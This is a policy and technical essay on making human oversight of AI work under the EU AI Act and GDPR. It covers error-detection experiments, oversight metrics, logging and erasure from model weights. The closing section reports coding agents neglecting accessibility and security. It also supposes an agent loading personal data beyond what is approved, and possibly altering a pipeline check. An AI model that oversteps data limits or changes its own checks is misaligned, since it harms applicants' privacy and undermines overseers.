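In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. There is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is, the defendant depends on the judge to notice when the score is wrong.

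In Green's other main example, Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the people who chose or sold the system more responsible than the people who used it.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss oversight because few people have defined effective oversight.

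Another reply is that Green discusses only a person's judgement at the moment of each decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add two layers of oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many decisions and compliance staff enforce legal duties. This would help when a credit-scoring system treats single mothers unfairly, because a loan officer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern, but a colleague with the monthly refusal rates can.

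The AI Act also requires risk management and testing before sale, so a provider cannot rely on oversight alone. These duties weaken Green's objection as applied to the Act, if authorities also enforce them. They do not address his point that some systems would be unjust even if they made no errors, and that good oversight could make those systems harder to oppose.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it. The agency would also have to present evidence that its form of human oversight works. Sterz and colleagues also call for empirical studies of oversight, so both sides have a reason to want such tests.

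### How well do people catch AI errors?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers, who each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed them in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent.

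One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this defect, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would find it, because the program would show a balance above zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. They made at least one check of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these the check was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

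Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A bank would therefore learn little by asking its loan officers whether they feel able to spot mistakes. Time spent was a better sign of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself.

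After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent, mainly because they targeted their checks better. The feedback may have helped, but practice could also explain some of the gain. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

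Discrimination may be even harder to notice than a programming error. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow advice from either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In its summary for the European Commission, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

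A particular bank cannot infer from these results how its own officers would perform. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on mostly artificial tasks. In the programming experiment, four of every six tasks contained a defect, so participants had more reason for suspicion than users of a system that is nearly always right. But nothing serious depended on their work, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. The share of silent defects fixed also varied, from 8 per cent in the hardest task to 75 per cent in the easiest.

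### Checklists and trials

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. In an empirical trial, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score.

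Checklists take little effort, and auditors already use them for other products. Filling one in can also lead a team to settle questions it has overlooked. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for instance, includes a list of questions about who is responsible for oversight and at which stages it takes place. When Gaube and colleagues filled in a similar template for a hiring system, they found that its two official overseers might each leave the work to the other.

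A team can complete an oversight checklist and still have overseers who catch no errors. It could tick an item such as "the overseer knows about automation bias" after giving a talk on the subject, even if the overseer still trusts the system too much. The checklist can't be complete either, because an auditor could always add another item about skills, working hours or screen layout.

A trial measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it costs much more. The team needs people who can design and interpret such studies, and the results may not apply to another bank or another kind of loan. The team may also have to repeat the trial after updating the system or changing staff. To measure fairness, it has to decide what counts as an error, and definitions of fairness can conflict. Small companies would find this especially difficult.

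Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding a trial when the checklist gives no clear answer. The table shows how a bank might do this for each of the four conditions.

| Condition | Checklist item | Test in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An override button exists | Override a test refusal and confirm that no letter goes out |
| Epistemic access | Officers have had training on the system's limits | Mix known errors into ordinary work and count how many the officers catch |
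| Self-control | Shifts have a maximum length | Compare the errors caught in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The job description includes preventing unfair refusals | Check whether officers who override more often get worse appraisals |

The override test takes an afternoon, and a developer can automate it. Counting the errors that reviewers catch takes more work, because the bank needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It could change the income figure in some old applications or insert recommendations that experts have found to be wrong. It must keep these cases separate from real decisions, so that no applicant receives a refusal from a test case.

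### Measuring one reviewer

Suppose the bank gives an officer 1,000 recommendations, of which it knows that 50 are wrong. The officer's decisions are as follows:

| | Officer rejects | Officer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer rejects, here 30/50, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations that the officer rejects, here 95/950, or 0.10.

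*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing such results with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons a person might miss an error. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error when they have some evidence of one.

The usual model assumes that each recommendation raises some level of suspicion in the officer, who rejects it if that level passes a threshold. It also assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for correct and wrong recommendations but a higher mean for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two means in standard deviations.

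To find it, we use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The officer rejects 10 per cent of correct recommendations, so the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. The officer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so the centre of the other curve is 0.25 above the threshold. The distance between the centres is therefore:

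d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

A d′ of zero would mean that the officer could not tell wrong recommendations from correct ones at all.

The response bias, c, measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ × [z(0.60) + z(0.10)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51

The positive value means the officer is reluctant to reject. If a manager told the officer to be more suspicious, the threshold might move to the midpoint while the sensitivity stayed the same. The officer would then catch about 39 of the 50 errors but wrongly reject about 210 correct recommendations. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the bank would have to raise the officer's sensitivity, perhaps by showing the applicant's documents beside the score.

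Review reduces the number of wrong recommendations that take effect from 50 to 20, but the officer also wrongly rejects 95 correct ones. If each rejection reverses the decision, the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115. Leaving aside the officer's pay, the review can still be worthwhile if an error that gets through does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection (95 wrong rejections divided by 30 errors caught). That may well be true if a rejection only sends the application to a second officer for twenty minutes, but it is less likely if a rejection means that a creditworthy family loses a house.

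Suppose that a second officer approves all 1,000 recommendations without reading them. This officer catches none of the 50 errors but rejects no correct recommendations, so 95 per cent of the final decisions are correct, compared with 88.5 per cent for the first officer. A manager who looked only at accuracy would prefer the second officer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy can also hide a subtler problem, a change in how much evidence people demand before they decide. The bank should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

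The team should also report how uncertain its results are. If officers catch 60 per cent of 50 test errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 46 to 72 per cent. Using more test errors would narrow that range, but if they became too common, officers might review more suspiciously than usual.

The bank still has to choose a pass mark, much as a provider does under Article 9. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

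### What can a log prove?

If the bank's log records only that an officer "reviewed" each recommendation, the careful officer and the one who approved everything leave identical entries. A log that also recorded each decision would show 125 rejections by the first officer and none by the second. Even then, an inspector could not be sure that the second officer had failed to look, because the system might have made no errors that month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. If an independent colleague finds obvious errors in that sample, the inspector has much better evidence of rubber-stamping.

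Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log cannot show whether the officer could have intervened at all. Such a log records which action took place, when, and whether the system permitted it. But a person's ability to intervene depends on having the authority to do so at that moment and enough time to use it.

For example, the log might show a refusal at 14:03:00 and a review at 14:03:05. The officer had one second to stop the letter if it went out at 14:03:01, but hours if it went out that evening. The bank would have recorded the refusal and the review in both cases, and so might satisfy its recording duty, but the officer had a real chance to intervene only in the second.

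Janssen states the requirement generally. A record can settle a factual question of this kind only if it identifies what each event was in legal terms and how the relevant events were connected. For the loan system, this could mean adding the following to the log:

- whether a person made the decision or the system approved it automatically after a time limit;
- who was on duty, and whether their account had permission to override at that moment;
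- when the recommendation appeared on the screen, and when the decision took effect;
- whether an override actually changed the decision.

These details would make the log more useful to an inspector, but they would also add to the personal data in it.

A log protected against tampering can still lack the facts needed to show that human oversight works. Janssen acknowledges that even a record with all of these facts is not sufficient, since people can label events falsely, leave some out or make bad decisions even when they have plenty of time. He does not claim that the AI Act prescribes a particular format. He has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer questions about oversight from different kinds of records, but has not yet reported results. If the panel with the ordinary log did as well as the panel with the fullest record, his argument would fail.

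The argument is convincing about whether the officer could have intervened, because the missing facts plainly matter. It does not cover how well the officer would have used that chance, so the bank also needs its results from the known errors. It should store these with the version of the model and the screen that the officers used, because if retraining changes the kinds of mistakes the system makes, an officer who caught 60 per cent of the old ones may catch far fewer of the new ones.

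## Which lessons carry over to machine-learning pipelines, and which do not?

Four lessons from privacy by design probably hold for machine learning. Companies should give developers concrete technical steps, test the system before release, enforce rules in shared infrastructure and track components from other companies. The steps have to change, because a model learns its behaviour from examples and may retain some of that data. Machine learning also adds difficulties that the privacy studies barely covered. Human oversight depends on staff the provider does not employ, and the logs that the AI Act requires can conflict with the duty to limit stored personal data.

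### One job-screening system, from data collection to retraining

Take the software company that sells a tool for ranking job applications to a supermarket chain. Suppose it uses another firm's language model to turn each CV into a list of jobs, qualifications and dates, and trains its own ranking model on past applications. At each stage of the pipeline, the company could turn a legal duty into something that a program can check:

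| Stage | Duty | Owner | Artefact | Automated check | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Use applications only for permitted purposes (GDPR) | Data manager, with a lawyer | List of sources and their original purposes | Loading script rejects a source with no approved purpose | Dated list of accepted and rejected sources |
| Training | Respect erasure requests (GDPR) | Machine-learning engineer | List of erased applicants' numbers | Training stops if a listed number is in the data | Run number, data version, result of the check |
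| Evaluation | Test against limits set in advance (Article 9) | Product manager | File of metrics and limits | Release script compares results with the file | Dated and signed test report |
| Release | Let recruiters override a result (Article 14) | Lead developer | Override test | Script overrides a dummy rejection and confirms that no letter goes out | Test result for this version |
| Operation | Record events (Article 12) | Operations engineer | Definition of the log fields | Nightly job looks for scores without a complete record | The log and a list of gaps |
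| Retraining | Reassess the system after changes (Article 9) | Compliance manager | Plan of changes assessed in advance | Pipeline blocks a change outside the plan | Comparison of the old and new versions |

The owners are suggestions, since the law places these duties on companies and not on particular employees.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes a toolkit that can help a company fill in such a table. The toolkit divides Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items, with 488 guiding questions. Researchers developed it with the compliance and development teams of an Italian bank.

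One question is whether the team recorded the original purpose of any personal data it uses for testing. Somebody who applied for a warehouse job in 2021 provided their data to get the job, and may never have expected it to help develop a commercial product. A lawyer has to decide whether the company may use the application. Once the team records that decision in the list of sources, the loading script can enforce it.

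The team answers other questions by stating its assumptions, such as which parts of a CV it expects to predict good job performance. To answer the toolkit's question about retraining, the team has to distinguish planned changes from a "substantial modification", which could require a new conformity assessment. The company might decide in advance that retraining on newer applications is a planned change if the inputs and limits stay the same, but that adding video interviews is not.

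The best questions require evidence. One question about human oversight is which tests or drills show that overseers can detect anomalies and stop the system. That is harder to answer with a policy document than "Is there adequate oversight?" would be, but the company still has to decide what is good enough. A small team may also struggle with 488 questions, since the start-up in the workshop study could spare its developers for only ninety minutes. The researchers have not yet tested the toolkit in user studies, and they plan to involve job applicants and civil society groups later.

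### A release test with a numerical limit

One question in the toolkit is which metrics and probabilistic thresholds the team has chosen and why they suit the system's purpose. For the ranking model, one important metric is how often it shortlists suitable women compared with suitable men.

Suppose experienced recruiters mark the suitable candidates in old applications that were not used to train the model. Before the test, the company decides that the shortlisting rate for suitable women may be at most five percentage points below that for suitable men. To allow for chance, the release script compares this limit with the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap, rather than with the measured gap.

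The model shortlists 840 of 1,000 suitable men and 820 of 1,000 suitable women, a gap of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is:

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) = 0.0168, or 1.68 percentage points

The upper end of the interval is therefore 2 + 1.645 × 1.68 = 4.8 percentage points. This is below 5, so the model passes.

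If the company had tested only 200 men and 200 women and found the same rates, the upper end would have been 8.2 percentage points and the script would have blocked the release. The team would then need more test data, though not necessarily a better model. One of the guiding questions is whether the sample is large enough for comparisons between groups. For example, a team that also wants to check older women needs enough of them in the test data.

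The test's reliability depends on the recruiters' labels. If recruiters underrate women who have taken career breaks, the test counts those women as unsuitable and doesn't measure how the model treats them. The toolkit therefore includes questions about who labelled the data and whether several people with different perspectives took part. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the system is lawful, because the company chose the five-point limit itself.

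The company needs to know applicants' sex to run this test, and a similar test for ethnic origin or disability would require data that the GDPR specially protects. A privacy officer who tells the team to delete every sensitive field may therefore make discrimination harder to find. According to the AI Act's preamble, providers may exceptionally process specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

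### Why reviewing the code is not enough

A colleague who reads the code of a deletion job can see that it skips the backup, if they think to look. But the code of a model that ranks job applicants may contain nothing about parental leave, even if the model has learned to mark down people with a two-year gap in their CV because past recruiters did. The preference is spread across numbers that the training algorithm set, and reading them one by one would not reveal it.

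Champions and privacy engineers can still review the code that loads data, writes logs and deletes records, but the team has to test the model's behaviour to check the ranking itself. It could submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in one career gap and compare the scores, or remove one feature from many CVs and measure how the ranking changes. The toolkit lists similar tests as evidence. However, a tester who doesn't think of parental leave won't test for it, just as a developer can overlook the backup.

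The team also has to test more often, because retraining can change the ranking model's behaviour even when the code stays the same. By contrast, a deletion job that worked in March will probably work in June if nobody has changed the code or the database. The team therefore has to apply "verify before release" to every release of a new model, including routine ones.

### A log record, and the conflict with data minimisation

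*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in a company's compliance with the AI Act, treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It also looks for a link to the system's version. This is an interpretation, since Article 12 doesn't list any fields for recruitment systems. But it is a sensible starting point, and the company could combine it with the times and permissions that Janssen considers necessary to show whether a person could have intervened:

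| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record number | 7719042 |
| System and version | CV ranker 3.2, training run 187 |
| Supplier's model | CV reader, version of 4 January 2028 |
| Input reference | Application 48213 |
| Time of score | 14 March 2028, 09:12:07 |
| Output | Score 0.61, rank 32 of 212 (the shortlist ends at 30) |
| Risk flag | Close to the cut-off |
| Reviewer | Account R-07, with permission to override |
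| Shown to reviewer | 14 March 2028, 10:40:15 |
| Reviewer's decision | Invite (reason 4: relevant experience missed) |
| Decision took effect | 14 March 2028, 17:00:00 |
| Delete after | 14 March 2029 |

An inspector could see from this record that the model left the applicant just off the shortlist, that a recruiter corrected this, and that the recruiter had more than six hours to do so. The inspector could also find the training run that produced the model. One question in the toolkit is whether the company logs every such borderline case or only unusual patterns across many applications. A log of patterns alone would not help this applicant challenge a rejection.

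*ComplianceAtlas* checks storage by comparing the company's stated retention period with the six-month minimum. This comparison is easy to automate, but the software may not follow the stated period. A tester should also check that a seven-month-old record still exists and that, in this example, a thirteen-month-old record has been deleted.

The record refers to the CV without copying it, which keeps the log small and avoids creating a second archive of rejected applicants' careers, addresses and perhaps illnesses. But if the company deletes the CV after a month, nobody can rerun the model to find out why it gave a score of 0.61. An investigator could do that if the log held the full CV, but the company would then be keeping much more personal data for a year.

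According to *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025), the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, both require data minimisation and traceability. The paper concludes that companies have to balance the two duties. It also argues that they should record erasures, which means keeping evidence about a person whose data they have just deleted. For each erasure, the job-screening company could keep only an internal number and the date.

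One compromise for the CVs is to store the fields the model used, without names or addresses, in a separate database with the same deletion date as the log. Only people investigating a complaint would have access. The traceability levels in the draft logging standard may help the company decide how much detail it needs, but a lawyer and an engineer still have to agree on the fields. The reviewer's account number is personal data too, and a manager could misuse it to measure how quickly each recruiter works.

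### Personal data in training files, checkpoints and weights

In the programming experiment, the deleted patient's data remained in a backup. A job applicant's data can similarly remain in training files and in figures calculated from them. During training, the program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let engineers resume after a failure. The application influences the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, in both the checkpoints and the finished model.

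The first difficulty is finding the copies. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) describes how Clearview AI trained a facial recognition system on billions of photos from the internet without labelling who was in them. When people asked it to erase their data, it could not identify all their photos, and several regulators fined it in 2022. The job-screening company can avoid this by storing an internal applicant number with every training example. It then has to keep that number for longer than training alone requires, because it needs the number to find the data to delete.

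Removing a job application from the training file does not change a model that has already learned from it. Sun and colleagues report that there is no general or efficient way to make a model forget selected training data. The privacy risk depends on the model. A small ranking model that uses years of experience and a few qualifications is unlikely to reveal any one applicant's CV. A large language model produces text, so it can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on.

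*Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) looked for leaks of personal data in models that write code. After an automatic assessment, a search of the code-sharing site GitHub and a human check, 13 of 378 names and 12 of 198 addresses from DeepSeek-V3 remained as confirmed leaks. Some of these may be coincidences, particularly common names, since a match on GitHub does not prove that the model memorised that page. Still, a company cannot assume that personal data disappears during training.

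A company that can extract applicants' addresses from its model has a legal problem as well as a technical one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, companies in the EU most often justify training with "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires a documented balancing test but not consent. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that this ground can be available for AI models, subject to conditions, including that the model itself is not found to contain personal data.

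The EDPB's advice to reapply erasure requests after restoring a backup suggests a workable routine for the ranking model:

1. The company deletes the application from its main database and adds the applicant's number to the list.
2. Before each retraining, a program removes everyone on the list from the training data.
3. Another program deletes checkpoints after a fixed period, such as 30 days.
4. The retrained model replaces the old one, and the company deletes the old weights.

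To test the routine, a colleague can add an invented applicant to the test version of the pipeline, request erasure, and then search every training file for the applicant's number. If the company retrains the model every three months, an erased application could still influence it for up to three months after the request, and a regulator might not accept that delay. A company that retrains once a year, or keeps old weights in case a new version fails, would find its practice harder to justify.

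It is better to keep the data out from the start. The ranking model doesn't need names, street addresses or photographs, so the loading script can drop them. Engineers can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that this did not significantly reduce code-writing models' ability to produce working programs. This is encouraging, although a ranking model trained on far fewer examples might lose more accuracy.

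### Rules in shared infrastructure

Meta's system for enforcing purpose limits attaches rules to data and tracks them between programs. Smaller companies could get part of this from storage software. The system in *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) stores each person's data with a list of permitted purposes, an expiry date and any objections. A program has to declare its purpose before it can read the data, and the system blocks access if the person has not allowed that purpose or the expiry date has passed.

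With such a system, the training program would declare its purpose as "train ranking model" and receive only the applications that the company may use for training. A new engineer or an AI coding agent would get the same result without knowing the rule. This is a strong reason to think the lesson carries over, especially at large companies where nobody knows the whole pipeline.

The protection is weaker after the program has read the data. A developer can declare a false purpose or save the training data in an ordinary file. The trained model's weights also combine thousands of applications with different permissions and expiry dates, and no storage system can separate them again. The company can still label the whole model with the strictest rules that apply to its training data. If any application came with a ban on advertising use, the infrastructure could then block an advertising program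 from loading the model.

### Pretrained models as third-party components

App developers often did not know what data their advertising and analytics packages collected. The job-screening company has a similar problem with the language model that reads CVs, but its engineers cannot solve it by recording network traffic. They can see what the model receives and returns, but not which documents it learned from. If it misreads foreign qualifications because few appeared in its training data, they will have to find this out through their own tests.

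The AI Act does little to help companies that build recruitment systems on a general-purpose model. The model's supplier has to prepare detailed documentation of its design and training choices, but only for the authorities. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, the companies building on the model receive a high-level subset of that documentation, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models adds little to it. These companies are still responsible for the finished recruitment system.

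A bank or a recruitment company needs to know whether a model suits high-risk uses, which weaknesses the supplier has found and when the model will change. It doesn't need all the details of how the model was made, and suppliers have legitimate trade secrets. The written agreement that the Act requires between provider and supplier could cover these points, but a start-up has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. The Act encourages the Commission's AI Office to recommend standard terms, but the Office had not published any when the researchers wrote their paper.

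Engineers can treat the supplier's model like any other component that may change without warning. They can request a fixed version, record its number in every log entry, and repeat the release test before accepting an update. The toolkit also recommends a fallback for when the supplier's service fails. An open model would allow more tests, such as analysing which words in a CV affected a score, but even with access to the weights, engineers may find it hard to explain the model's behaviour.

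### Oversight by another company's staff

The privacy studies mostly concerned developers who could, at least in principle, do all the required work themselves, such as writing a program that deletes records no matter who runs it. But the effectiveness of an override button depends on the person using it, who in this example works for the supermarket chain.

The software company could test its screen with twenty experienced recruiters and find that they catch most planted errors. The chain might then give the task to store managers who have five minutes per vacancy and have never seen the instructions. The software company has no authority over the managers' hours, training or incentives, which Article 26 leaves largely to the deployer.

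The provider can still make good oversight easier. One of the toolkit's guiding questions is what limits on workload and delay are necessary for a person to intervene in time, so the provider could state a maximum number of applications per hour in its instructions. It could also supply invented applications with known errors, which the chain would use to measure how often its own managers catch errors and how often they raise false alarms. Another guiding question is how the provider reassesses oversight when the model, data or interface changes. The chain may have to repeat the measurement after a major update, which it will probably do only if somebody there is responsible for it.

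### How people who build AI products approach privacy

All these steps take effort from teams that may see little reward for it. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people from 25 companies who had done privacy work on consumer AI products, such as chatbots and recommendation systems. Sixteen were researchers, 13 software engineers and 13 designers, and some held more than one role.

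When describing privacy, participants most often mentioned leaks and unauthorised access (14 of 35), followed by the risk of data being linked to a particular person (10). Only two mentioned using data for a new purpose without consent, and participants did not discuss whether an attacker could reconstruct training data from a model. The interviewers deliberately avoided suggesting AI-specific risks, so the counts do not measure what participants knew. Still, the answers resemble those of the software developers who equated privacy with security a decade earlier.

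Nineteen people mentioned compliance with laws and company policies as a motive for privacy work, making it the most common one. Nine mentioned business interests, and five mentioned a personal sense of responsibility. Compliance could also become a reason to stop working on privacy. One designer asked colleagues to consider users' concerns and was told that the product already met the requirements.

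The drawbacks were more specific to machine learning. Nineteen participants mentioned extra engineering work, and seven said that privacy could make models less accurate, for instance by leaving less data to train on. A product director at a job-matching company described an "aggressive" policy of deleting inactive customers' data. The policy protected those customers, but the data scientists lost historical data they could have used as a baseline. The job-screening company would face the same choice if it wanted to compare this year's shortlists with those from five years ago.

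Participants had access to training and experts, but little help with the specific product they were building. Eighteen had received privacy training, but it was often too general to be useful. Nine found it hard to apply the requirements to their product, and four said they could not follow how data moved through all their organisation's models and systems. One technical lead noted that a postcode can stand in for race because of where people live, a problem that a general course on passwords and consent would not cover.

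Everyone in the study had worked on privacy, so other AI teams may do less. Later research found similar problems. Wang and Groth's interviewees in 2025 also struggled to trace data through large companies. Horstmann and colleagues cite a study by Kilhoffer and colleagues in which privacy engineers turned legal requirements into technical guidelines, but the engineers' organisations focused on baseline compliance. These findings support giving AI teams concrete steps for their own product. They also suggest that many teams will do only what the steps require, so the company should choose the steps carefully.

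### Do AI coding tools write compliant code?

AI tools now write much of the code that these steps concern, and they often repeat human developers' mistakes. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,875 Android apps, focusing on those with at least 10 million downloads, and found that 46 per cent allowed automatic backups without any rules on which data to include. The researchers then gave 30 app descriptions to three language models and the coding tool Cursor, without mentioning privacy. Each produced between 46 and 59 data-minimisation faults, and unrestricted backups were the most common fault for all four.

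The researchers then added their own coding guidelines to the prompts, such as defining exactly which data a backup may contain. The number of faults fell to zero for all four tools. This is the best evidence that concrete technical steps work for AI tools as well as people. However, the researchers counted only the ten kinds of problem that the guidelines covered, and did not report whether the apps still worked. The models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also no longer the newest.

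Other studies found that instructions helped less. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested coding agents on 500 tasks in existing software projects, each with its own rules for contributors. Giving agents the relevant rules in advance raised compliance by only 8.75 per cent on average. An agent changing a large existing project has more to get right than one writing a small app from scratch, which may explain much of the difference.

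In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites using more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The prompts described the features but did not ask for accessibility. The researchers then checked whether people with disabilities could use the sites, as American and European laws require of many websites. None was fully accessible, although 80 had a perfect score for doing what the prompt asked. Every site had text or other elements with too little colour contrast.

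Nearly half of the agents' readable reasoning records mentioned accessibility, but no agent ran a specific check for it. In this respect, the agents resembled the developers who discussed privacy problems aloud but left them out of their documents.

Huq and colleagues then had the agents rebuild 24 of the sites twice, once with general accessibility instructions and once with instructions and scripts for checking contrast. The general instructions raised the average accessibility score from 88 to 92 out of 100. With the contrast scripts, the share of elements with poor contrast fell from 12.5 to 4 per cent. No site became fully accessible. The general instructions also lowered the score for working features by 19 points on average, which a company that tested only accessibility would have missed.

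*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with older models. When an agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, 57 per cent of its solutions worked, but only 11.8 per cent were secure. Giving agents hints about possible weaknesses did not solve the problem. The researchers chose tasks in which human programmers had introduced security flaws, so the agents would probably do better on ordinary work.

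These studies cover data minimisation, accessibility, project rules and security, but none tested the AI Act's duties. They still give the job-screening company good reason to put specific steps in its coding agents' instructions and to check the results separately. An agent writing the code that loads applications may copy the whole table, including names and addresses, because that is the easiest way to make the training run work. An instruction to load only the approved fields should make this less likely. When the instruction fails, a pipeline check that rejects all other fields would catch the extra data, provided the agent cannot change the check.
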